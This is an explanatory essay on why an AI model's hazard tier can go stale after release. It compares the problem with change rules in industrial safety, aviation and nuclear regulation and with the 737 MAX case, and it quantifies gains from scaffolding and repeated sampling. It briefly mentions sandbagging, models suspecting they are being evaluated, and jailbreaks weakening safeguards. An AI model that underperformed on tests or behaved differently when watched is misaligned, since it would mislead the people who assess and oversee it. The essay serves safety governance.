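# How an AI model's hazard tier can go out of date after release

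## What does a hazard tier assume about the thing it grades?

A hazard tier is the level that a developer or regulator assigns to an AI model according to the severe harm the model could enable or cause. The tier determines the safeguards the model needs, such as who may use it and how well the developer must protect its files against theft. Developers usually set the tier by testing the model before release. But people keep finding ways to do more with a general-purpose model, one that writes, programs and answers questions on almost any subject, after it is released. They write better instructions for it, connect it to other software or train it further, and many of them have no connection to the developer. The model can gain abilities that the tested version lacked while its tier stays the same. Re-tiering means moving a released model to a higher or lower tier.

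Engineers were grading dangerous systems long before AI developers were, and their experience shows how a grade can become wrong even though nobody has changed the system.

### Integrity levels

An integrity level is the grade of rigour or reliability that engineers demand of a function, in proportion to the risk attached to it. The most widely copied scheme comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a protective function that has to act once a year or less, each level corresponds to a band of failure probabilities:

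| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical plant vessel would run out of control once in 10 years if nothing stopped it, and the operator can tolerate such an accident once in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off must then reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000 / 10 = 500, so it may fail on at most one demand in 500, or 0.2%, which corresponds to SIL 2.

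Now the operator runs the plant harder, and the pressure runs away every year. The tolerable accident rate is unchanged, so the factor rises to 5,000 and the shut-off may fail on only 0.02% of demands, which is SIL 3. The same device, still failing on 0.2% of demands, would let an accident through every 500 years, ten times as often as the operator can accept.

A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a function in a particular plant with a particular rate of demand, so safety engineers object to phrases like "SIL 2 software". If the plant changes, the level may need to be reassessed under the standard's rules for modifications.

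The parallel with AI is loose, because a SIL grades the protection, by how reliable the shut-off must be, while an AI tier grades the source of the hazard, which in the example would be the vessel. Aviation is a closer parallel. Certifiers sort airborne software into levels A to E by how severe the effects of its failure would be, from loss of the aircraft at level A to no effect on safety at level E. But flight software has a defined job, so engineers can work through the ways it might fail. A general-purpose model doesn't, and much of the harm that worries its developers would come from the model working very well for someone who would misuse it.

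### Tiers for AI models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model is Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

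OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the company's first Critical designation, for the cyber abilities of its model Astra. In November, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, after rating its predecessor High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The tier definitions may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework.

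Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the expertise a model replaces. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. Another covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. The company calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the test reports that accompany its models.

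These lines may not be sharp. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had crossed only one threshold. An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties. When Mythos 5.2 came out, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that it fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would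 have met the threshold. A SIL specifies a numerical failure rate, but OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk and Anthropic's requirement of "a strong argument" don't translate into one.

The European Union's AI Act creates a legal tier for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities. It presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. That count describes how the developer made the model, so better instructions or more powerful tools do not change it. Company tiers and legal duties already overlap. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Act's code of practice and a Californian transparency law.

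OpenAI's hazard tiers grade more than the model alone. The company judged Astra to be Critical "with the right tools and access", and its threshold for cyberattacks refers to a "tool-augmented model".

### Weights and what surrounds them

Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds to an input. A system is the model plus everything around it: the instructions in its prompt, the tools it can use, the safeguards that screen its work, and usually a scaffold. A scaffold is a program that plans steps, stores notes, runs tools and feeds the results back to the model. Someone looking for a flaw in software can paste the code into a chat window and ask the model to find it. They can also put the same model in a scaffold that lets it run the code, read the error, change its guess and try again two hundred times. The second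 arrangement uses the same weights but far more inference compute, the computation spent running a model rather than training it.

Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further, often on a small set of examples for one purpose. Elicitation is the effort to get the best possible performance from a model on a task, whether by fine-tuning or other means.

C(w, e) is what weights w achieve with enhancements e, which are the prompt, scaffold, tools and inference compute. C is best read as a score in a single field, since an enhancement that helps a model attack computers may not improve its performance in chemistry. The score also assumes a particular kind of user. CB-1 is about novices and CB-2 is about professional teams, and the same model can help one group a lot and the other very little.

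No test measures a model's weights alone. Anthropic had teams of experts work on design problems with Mythos 5.2, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the system card, in a passage that thezvi quotes, also reports significant operational problems that came from product surfaces and tool use and not necessarily from the model. The exercise can't show whether better tools would have raised the scores with the same weights, because the graders scored the model together with its product surfaces and tools.

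The assessed configuration consists of the weights, prompts, scaffold, tools, compute budget and safeguards that the developer tested before release. Let w₀ be its weights and e₀ its enhancements. The assessors measure C(w₀, e₀) and compare it with a threshold T. If C(w₀, e₀) is below T, the difference T − C(w₀, e₀) is the safety margin. A careful developer picks a strong e₀. OpenAI aims to test with the highest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and to include fine-tuning if it intends to release the weights. These choices improve the measurement, but it still covers only one configuration at one date.

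### The best pair within reach

The hazard depends on what users can do, and users are free to try other pairs. Let R(t) be the set of all pairs (w, e) that they can reach at time t, including weights they have fine-tuned themselves. The effective capability of the model is then

M(t) = the maximum of C(w, e) over all pairs in R(t).

A tier based on C(w₀, e₀) stays correct only while M(t) is below T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 60 on some test and the assessors measured a score of 50. A year later, someone unconnected to the assessment publishes a scaffold that raises the same weights' score to 65. The tier is now wrong, even though the original score is still correct. The consequences depend on who holds the weights.

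If the developer released the weights openly, anyone may have a copy, along with any prompt, scaffold or fine-tuned variant that fits on a disk. Every pair that users could reach yesterday is still within reach today, and new ones are added, so R(t) is contained in R(t+1). The maximum over a set cannot drop when the set only gains members, so M(t+1) ≥ M(t). The developer can publish a safer version or withdraw the download page, but neither step removes a pair from the disks of people who already have it. The download also never included the filters that ran on the developer's own servers.

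The argument applies only to enhancements that a user can keep, since a scaffold that depends on somebody's paid online service stops working when the service closes. It also applies only to scores on a fixed task, whereas real targets change. Brian Grinstead of the browser maker Mozilla, quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), said that each round of hardening Firefox with Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". A model that could break into last year's browser may fail against this year's. The harm can shrink while M stays the same, but only because other people have improved the defences.

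The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can remove pairs from R(t), which can lower M. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model. Fable is open to the public, and separate programs called classifiers check the requests sent to it. When they block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and when they block a biology request, Opus 5 does. Mythos has looser safeguards and goes mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The same weights therefore have two different sets of reachable pairs, and for some requests the provider changes w itself in the middle of a conversation.

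The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this kind of control makes misuse of hosted models relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does, and the provider can then withdraw the model. That is plausible for a gradual rise in ordinary cybercrime. It is weaker for the harms that OpenAI tracks, which the company selects partly because their damage is immediate or beyond remedy. A provider also sees the requests that reach its servers but not always the scaffold that sends them, so outsiders can raise M for a hosted model too. And if thieves copy the weights, the provider has no more control over their copy than it would over an openly released model.

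### Four ways a tier goes out of date

A model's capability increases when someone uses a new scaffold, a new tool or a round of fine-tuning to get a higher score than any before. The original assessment may have been faultless, but its result no longer describes the best that users can do with the model.

Existing capability is discovered when the better pair was within reach on the day of release but no assessor had tried it. M has not changed, but the estimate of it was too low. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The usual cause is that assessors lacked time or skill. A less common one is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test than in real conditions. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says that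 this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. This weakens the inference from test results to real-world behaviour, though it is not evidence that either model held back on a capability test.

The line between adding a capability to a model and discovering one it already had is blurry. An assessor could in principle type today a clever prompt that is first published next year. A workable rule is to ask whether the assessors could have found the prompt with methods known on the test date. If so, the test was too weak. If not, more effort with those methods would not have helped, and the remedy has to be a wider margin or a later retest.

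Access widens when more people can reach an existing pair, or when the model itself can reach more. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers, and CNA reported that the company planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer of its programme for advanced security work. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 inside a code-scanning product to enterprise customers who have not gone through its cyber vetting. Both steps leave the model's capabilities unchanged, and a narrow product gives less than direct access would, but more people might misuse the model as a result. Anthropic includes access in one of its thresholds, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and a moderate capacity to act on their own and to deceive. A company could move an unchanged model past that threshold just by connecting it to more of its internal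 systems. Of the four ways, this is the closest to the pressure vessel, where the device stayed the same and the demands on it grew.

Safeguards weaken when an attacker finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, or when the provider relaxes the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% after release to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Total blocks fell by about another 55% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. That could be true, since an attacker would gain almost nothing if nearly all the removed blocks had been on harmless questions. The number of blocks doesn't separate harmless requests from dangerous ones, so testing the claim requires attacking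 the new filter and seeing what gets through.

A single decision can cause several of these changes at once. If a developer publishes the weights of a model it used to host, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, the server-side filters no longer apply, and anyone who can pay for the computing time can do fine-tuning that the developer once controlled.

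## How do safety-critical industries decide that a change reopens an assessment?

Operators of dangerous equipment change it often, and they can't repeat the whole safety assessment whenever a technician replaces a sensor. Engineers instead do a change impact analysis, a documented study of what a proposed change would affect and which safety work they must redo. The study is only worthwhile if it takes much less work than a new assessment. With machinery it often does, because engineers can trace how one part affects another.

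### Change impact analysis in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases. The early phases cover hazard analysis, the middle phases cover design, installation and validation, and the last phases cover operation, modification and decommissioning. In IEC (1997), an early text of the standard's first part, the modification phase can be summarized in five steps. A second edition came out in 2010, so the current wording may differ.

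1. A person with authority issues a written request. It names the hazards that the change may affect, the change itself and the reason for it.
2. Engineers analyse the impact on every safety-related system. They do enough hazard and risk analysis to show how much earlier work needs repeating, and they take account of other changes under way and of the risks while the work is going on.
3. Managers use that analysis to decide whether to authorise the change.
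4. If the change affects functional safety, the team returns to the appropriate earlier phase and carries out every later phase again.
5. The team verifies and validates the results afresh. It keeps a dated record of the request, the analysis, the new results and every document that had to change.

ABB, an equipment maker, adds in its guide *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* that a second competent person, independent of the first, should review the impact report. (An SIS is a safety instrumented system, such as an automatic shut-off.) ABB also advises the team to restart at the first phase the change affects.

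The amount of work depends on how far back the team has to go. Suppose a plant operator replaces the pressure sensor in an automatic shut-off with a newer model. The hazard and the tolerable failure rate are unchanged, so the team can return to the design phase, show that the new sensor is reliable enough, then install and validate it. Now suppose the operator fills the vessel with a more explosive solvent. The shut-off is unchanged, but a failure would do more damage, so the team has to go back to the hazard analysis, which reopens every later result. IEC notes that a full hazard analysis after a modification may show that different safety integrity levels are needed. It also warns engineers not to reuse the original test procedures without checking that they are still valid for a plant in operation.

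IEC's list of possible reasons for a request includes changes to the equipment or its use, new legislation and performance below target. Plant staff log the time and cause of each demand on the safety system, and engineers compare the real rate with the rate they assumed in the risk analysis. If demands come more often than predicted, the engineers revise the analysis. The operator in the SIL example, who ran the plant harder, would find out this way that the old level no longer sufficed.

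### US rules for aircraft and reactors

A company can carry out the IEC procedure entirely on its own. American aircraft and reactor rules also specify when the company needs a regulator's approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, and *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, governs later alterations. The equivalent for reactors is the Code's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, which nuclear engineers call 10 CFR 50.59 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces.

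| Rule | Test | Who judges first | What follows if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, modification | Does the change affect the functional safety of any safety system? | The company | The team returns to an earlier phase and repeats the later ones |
| FAA, major change | Does it appreciably affect weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer supplies data and shows that the change complies |
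| FAA, significant change | Does it depart from the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions behind the certificate? | The FAA | The change must generally meet today's regulations and not just older ones |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Does it meet any of eight criteria? | The reactor's licensee | The licensee needs a licence amendment before making the change |

Every change is either major or minor, and the FAA can let a manufacturer approve minor changes by an agreed method before sending the agency any data. The manufacturer makes the initial classification, so it decides whether anyone outside the company looks at the change beforehand. There is no numerical threshold for what counts as an "appreciable" effect.

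When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it considers the change together with all relevant earlier ones, so a manufacturer can't get a large redesign through as a series of small steps. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, anyone proposing a sufficiently extensive change in design, power, thrust or weight must apply for a new certificate. A further restriction on engines resembles one in AI testing. Approval of a major change covers only the specific engine configuration that the applicant changed, unless the applicant names other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with them.

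A reactor licensee compares a proposed change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers analysed, including the operator actions and response times they assumed. The licensee then judges the change against eight criteria. Four concern "more than a minimal increase" in a known risk: the frequency of an analysed accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two concern the possibility of a different type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. Another protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

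The last criterion covers changes to the analysis rather than to the plant. A licensee needs an amendment if it departs from the safety report's method of evaluation, unless the new results are essentially the same or more cautious, or the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose. Without this criterion, a licensee could make a risky change look harmless by switching to a less cautious method.

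The rule also covers tests and experiments, including running unaltered equipment outside its design basis. A licensee that decides it doesn't need approval must still write down why and send the NRC a summary of each such evaluation at least every 24 months. It must also keep its records of changes to the plant for as long as it holds the licence.

The nuclear rule may be weaker than the FAA's at catching small changes that add up. The licensee compares each change with the safety report "as updated", which already includes the effects of earlier changes. This helps with spotting interactions between changes, but the wording could allow a series of small increases to pass one at a time while the total grew. The regular summaries give the NRC a chance to notice this.

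The rule took its present form in a revision by NRC (1999), and that form may not last. The NRC is revising its regulations wholesale under a presidential order, and it plans to set stringent thresholds for when it may demand design changes to a reactor under construction.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that the original design would act only at higher speeds, in conditions airliners do not normally meet. That design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

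In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing redesigned MCAS to act at those speeds too and raised the limit on its stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. The limit applied to each command, not to the total. FAA (2020), the agency's summary of its later review, reports that MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount whatever its current position. If a sensor was faulty, MCAS would act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch used to correct it. MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157.

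The severity of an MCAS failure depended on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing's internal documents put a typical reaction at about four seconds. They also recorded that a company test pilot had found in a simulator in 2012 that a reaction slower than 10 seconds would be catastrophic. According to Fortune (2020), a Boeing employee asked at the time whether the company should raise the system's risk rating. The House committee concluded that Boeing never properly addressed the concern. Boeing also did not report the simulator result to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

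The simulator test came more than three years before the redesign, so the rating was already questionable at 0.6 degrees. Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an uncommanded activation as serious enough to need redundancy, so MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. An earlier version on an Air Force tanker used both of the tanker's sensors, acted only once per activation, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

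The rating also depended on equipment outside MCAS. A 2014 internal email described an MCAS failure as minor if the cockpit alerted the crew to it and major otherwise. Boeing later dropped a planned indicator light for MCAS, and one of its chief engineers told Congress that an existing warning light had taken over its function.

Two senior managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. One of them, Michael Teal, later told the committee that a change to MCAS would mean updating the certification plans, the documents in which Boeing set out how it would show compliance. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel to which the FAA invited nine other aviation regulators, found that neither those plans nor the preliminary safety assessment covered the new low-speed role. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that the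 panel also found that Boeing's documents did not present the system "as a complete and integrated function".

About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it.

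Boeing denies that it hid anything. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that the design of MCAS had changed and now covered low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded system operate during certification flights. Its lawyers added that employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators and described it as new. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, defended leaving MCAS out of the manuals, saying that pilots needed training in flying the aircraft, not in the details of its systems. After the review panel reported, Boeing promised to work with the FAA on the panel's recommendations (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*).

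Some independent evidence supports Boeing's account. The Columbian, reporting on a later audit, noted that the FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew about the expansion, although few others at the agency did. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which published the audit, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A draft FAA review, described in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, also found that Boeing had complied with every requirement, but implied that the assumptions about pilot reactions were faulty. The committee's Democratic majority produced the House report, and Republican members declined to endorse it. Their senior member, Sam Graves, said the investigation had started from its conclusion and "worked backwards from there", according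 to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

These accounts can be reconciled. Boeing could tell some FAA staff about MCAS's wider range, and even let them fly it, without anybody revisiting the hazard assessment. The auditors' finding makes the case more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the rules, because it suggests that a company can follow the process and still end up with an assessment of the wrong design.

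One reason is that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models, according to the inspector general's report, as quoted in The Columbian. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it. Boeing also had a motive for playing it down. The minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that if staff emphasised MCAS as a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The staff agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, a description the House committee concedes was technically accurate.

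By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing, up from 28 of 87 three years earlier. It initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS, but delegated that too in the last few months before certification.

The review panel believed that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would have demanded an issue paper, a formal study of an unusual design question. It thought such a paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The panel was judging in hindsight, and we can't infer from one disaster how often change rules fail, because nobody holds inquiries into changes that go well.

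The response to the crashes is better evidence for going back to an early phase. Boeing first focused on the conditions under which MCAS would activate and reset. The FAA then took a broader approach, and together they reviewed the whole safety analysis. They found another possible failure, in the flight control computers, which was extremely unlikely but would have required the pilots to intervene in time. Fixing only the known fault would have left this one in place. But the FAA alone spent more than 60,000 hours on the review.

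Congress responded by taking some of the judgement away from manufacturers. A 2020 law requires them to give the FAA defined "safety critical information" about large airliners, including details of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any later design change, or newly discovered information, that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA's draft policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, concludes that no such design change can count as minor. Under that policy, Boeing could not have treated a fourfold increase in MCAS's authority as a minor change, whatever it called the system.

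### How far the rules fit a general-purpose model

The assessment went out of date even though Boeing made the change itself, approved it at a recorded meeting and knew to a tenth of a degree what it had altered. An AI developer may have none of these advantages when its model becomes more capable.

The rules fit best when the developer makes the change. When Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5, it made the decision itself, knew when the change would take effect and could test the looser filter beforehand. The same is largely true when a developer updates a model's weights or adds a tool to its own product. In these cases a company could follow the five IEC steps almost as written.

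These industries' rules fit badly when an outsider writes a better scaffold for an AI model. In aviation, when a change requires a new type certificate, whoever proposes the change must apply for it, even if they are not the original manufacturer. But few people can redesign an airliner, whereas anyone can write a prompt, and a regulator could not process an application for each one. Most people who write scaffolds or prompts also would not know they had anything to report, because a scaffold built to fix software bugs may turn out to be good at exploiting them.

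The developer may not know about the change either. If the weights are openly released, it learns of the change only if somebody publishes the result. A developer that hosts its model can log usage, much as the plant operator logs demands. Suppose its assessors allowed the model $100 of inference compute per task, and two years later the logs show customers routinely spending $5,000 (both figures are invented). The assessors' picture of how people use the model is then out of date, even though nobody has altered the weights. The logs are a less reliable guide to customers' scaffolds.

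Even a developer that knows about a change will struggle to analyse its impact. An aircraft engineer can follow a signal from the sensor through the computer to the stabiliser, and can often rule out an effect on the landing gear without testing it. Nobody can work out what a new prompt does to a model's ability in chemistry just by reading it. The developer has to run the chemistry tests, which repeats part of the assessment. Change impact analysis is attractive because it avoids such repetition, and most of that benefit is lost here.

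Some of the saving remains. The tracked areas in company frameworks, such as OpenAI's three, give the analyst a short list of harms to check, somewhat like the list of accidents in a reactor's safety report. But a short list is of little help with the nuclear criterion about accidents of a different type. A developer can also approve a pure restriction without testing it. If a provider removes a tool or lowers a spending limit and adds nothing, the set of reachable pairs R(t) can't grow, so the effective capability M(t) can't rise. Replacing one filter with another is not a pure restriction, because the new filter may let through something that the old one stopped.

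Timing is a harder problem because a reactor licensee must get a license amendment before making the change, whereas an outsider's scaffold is already in use when the developer first hears of it. The reassessment can therefore only limit how long the old tier remains in force. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and a provider could withdraw a hosted model about as fast, but no one can withdraw every copy of open weights.

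The FAA's test of whether the certification assumptions still hold transfers much better. It applies regardless of who broke the assumption or whether anyone changed the product. A developer could list the assumptions behind a model's tier: the largest compute budget its assessors tried, the best scaffold they knew of, the expertise of the expected users, the share of attacks that the filters stopped, and that nobody outside the company has the weights. An outside researcher with a better scaffold could then show that a specific assumption on the list was false.

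The list of assumptions has to be honest and complete. The Columbian reports that the safety assessment Boeing submitted to the FAA for the MAX left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing's rating was too low if it overestimated the pilots' speed, whereas an AI model's tier is too low if its assessors underestimate the skill of the people misusing it.

Developers also need to add up small improvements. In the earlier invented case, the threshold is 60 and the assessors measured 50. Suppose that five new scaffolds then come out one after another, each adding two points. A developer that compares each scaffold only with the previous one sees five minor changes, even though the fifth brings the model to the threshold. The FAA's practice of counting earlier changes would suggest measuring from the assessed configuration instead. By that measure, the improvements have used up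 40% of the safety margin by the second scaffold and 60% by the third.

IEC 61508 warns about old test procedures. The warning applies fairly strongly to AI, because a test that many models pass easily can't reveal further gains. Under the nuclear rule, though, a new evaluation method is itself a reason to involve the regulator. A developer can satisfy both, even though they seem to conflict, by running the old and new tests on the same version of the model before switching. If that version looks safer on the new test, the difference comes from the test.

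AI developers can easily adopt the duty to write down reasons. A developer that decides an event doesn't warrant reassessment can explain why in a page or two and let someone independent check it. Such a record might have shown the FAA which assumption about pilots Boeing's engineers were relying on when they assessed MCAS, though it would not have made their assessment correct.

AI developers have much the same incentive as Boeing had in 2013, since a higher tier can mean delays, tighter security and fewer customers. A definition of a significant change, fixed in advance, would make it harder for them to argue that a new capability is just an extension of an old one. The 2020 aviation law is a useful precedent because it covers newly discovered information as well as design changes. A rule that covered only changes would miss capabilities that an AI model already had at release but nobody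 had discovered.

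## How much more can the same model do with better prompting and scaffolding?

A model's score C(w, e) can rise after release even if the developer never changes its weights and nobody connects it to anything new, because users can change the enhancements e. Researchers have measured such gains by running the same model on the same tasks with different enhancements. In some experiments the score barely changed, and in others it tripled.

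### Four ways to raise a score

The easiest method is to change the prompt. A user can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask the model to work through the problem step by step. Working step by step helps because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. A model that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next step.

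Recent models reason step by step without being told to, and users can pay for more reasoning. Providers offer the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. At a higher level, the model does more hidden reasoning before it answers, which gives it more chances to notice a mistake and go back.

A model's output is also partly random, so a user can ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer. A person, an automatic test, a second model or a majority vote might select that answer.

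A scaffold can combine all of these, for example by asking the model for a plan, checking each result and starting again if the model gets stuck. If the record of a long job exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Engineers call this compaction.

### Fifty tries at 5%

If a model succeeds at a task on 5% of tries, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. An assessor who ran the task once would almost certainly record a failure, while a user who ran it 50 times would probably succeed at least once.

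The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the user can recognise a success. Neither is safe to assume.

A 5% success rate is usually an average over many tasks. If the model always solves 5 tasks in a hundred and never solves the other 95, fifty tries at each task will solve no more tasks than one try. If it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, the average is still 5%, but fifty tries at each will solve only about half the tasks. All the runs use the same weights and prompt, so they share gaps in knowledge and misreadings of the question. After twenty failures in a row on one task, the chance that the next try fails is higher than the 95% the average suggests.

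McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that models can run out of new ideas quickly. They let models submit up to 999 answers to a task within one long run, and a second model ended the run when it judged three answers in a row equivalent. When the models got no hint about whether an answer was right, at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks ended this way. The models were continuing from their earlier answers, so answers from fresh runs might vary more.

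Recognising success is the harder part. The 92% success rate from fifty tries is useful only to someone who can pick out the few good answers from dozens of bad ones. This is easy in much of programming, because tests can check the code. It is harder on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the share of exam questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when the test harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points without that feedback.

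Even the 9.3 points are generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model could identify it. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, because models reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that having another model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

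Running a model many times at low cost probably adds more to the hazard in cyberattacks than in biology. An attacker can often see at once whether a cyberattack has worked, while checking an answer in biology may take weeks in a laboratory.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Seven extra points on a hacking test and seven on a maths exam may be improvements of very different size. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for them. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Their method has four steps:

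1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on some test. Multiplying the compute by k then adds 10 × log₁₀ k points. If a scaffold adds 7 points, k is 10^0.7, so the scaffold raises the score as much as using about five times the training compute would.

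The result depends heavily on how much extra training compute raises the test score. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, the same 7-point gain is equivalent to only 2.2 times the compute. A small gain can be equivalent to thousands of times the compute on a test where extra training barely helps.

A factor of 5 could matter when a tier is based on training compute. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations is below that threshold, but with the scaffold in the example, it would perform on that test like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25.

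Davidson and colleagues applied the method to published results. Most of the enhancements they studied were worth more than a factor of 5 and some more than 20. Several of them involve tools or further training. These four mostly leave the model alone:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Where | Cost of a run, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 | SuperGLUE, a language test | 5 to 50 times |
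| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | Many benchmarks | 10 times |
| A scaffold that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 | HumanEval, a programming test | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | Mathematical word problems | 200 times |

The second model in the last row is a fine-tuned copy of the first, and the fine-tuning took about 0.05% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues worried about how little such improvements cost. They cited an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million, which few organisations can afford, whereas a great many people can afford to write a prompt or a scaffold.

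The gains varied a lot from test to test. Solved examples gave a gain of a factor of more than 26 on SuperGLUE but only about 2 on two other tests. Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gains from step-by-step reasoning using newer models on different tests, and these were smaller.

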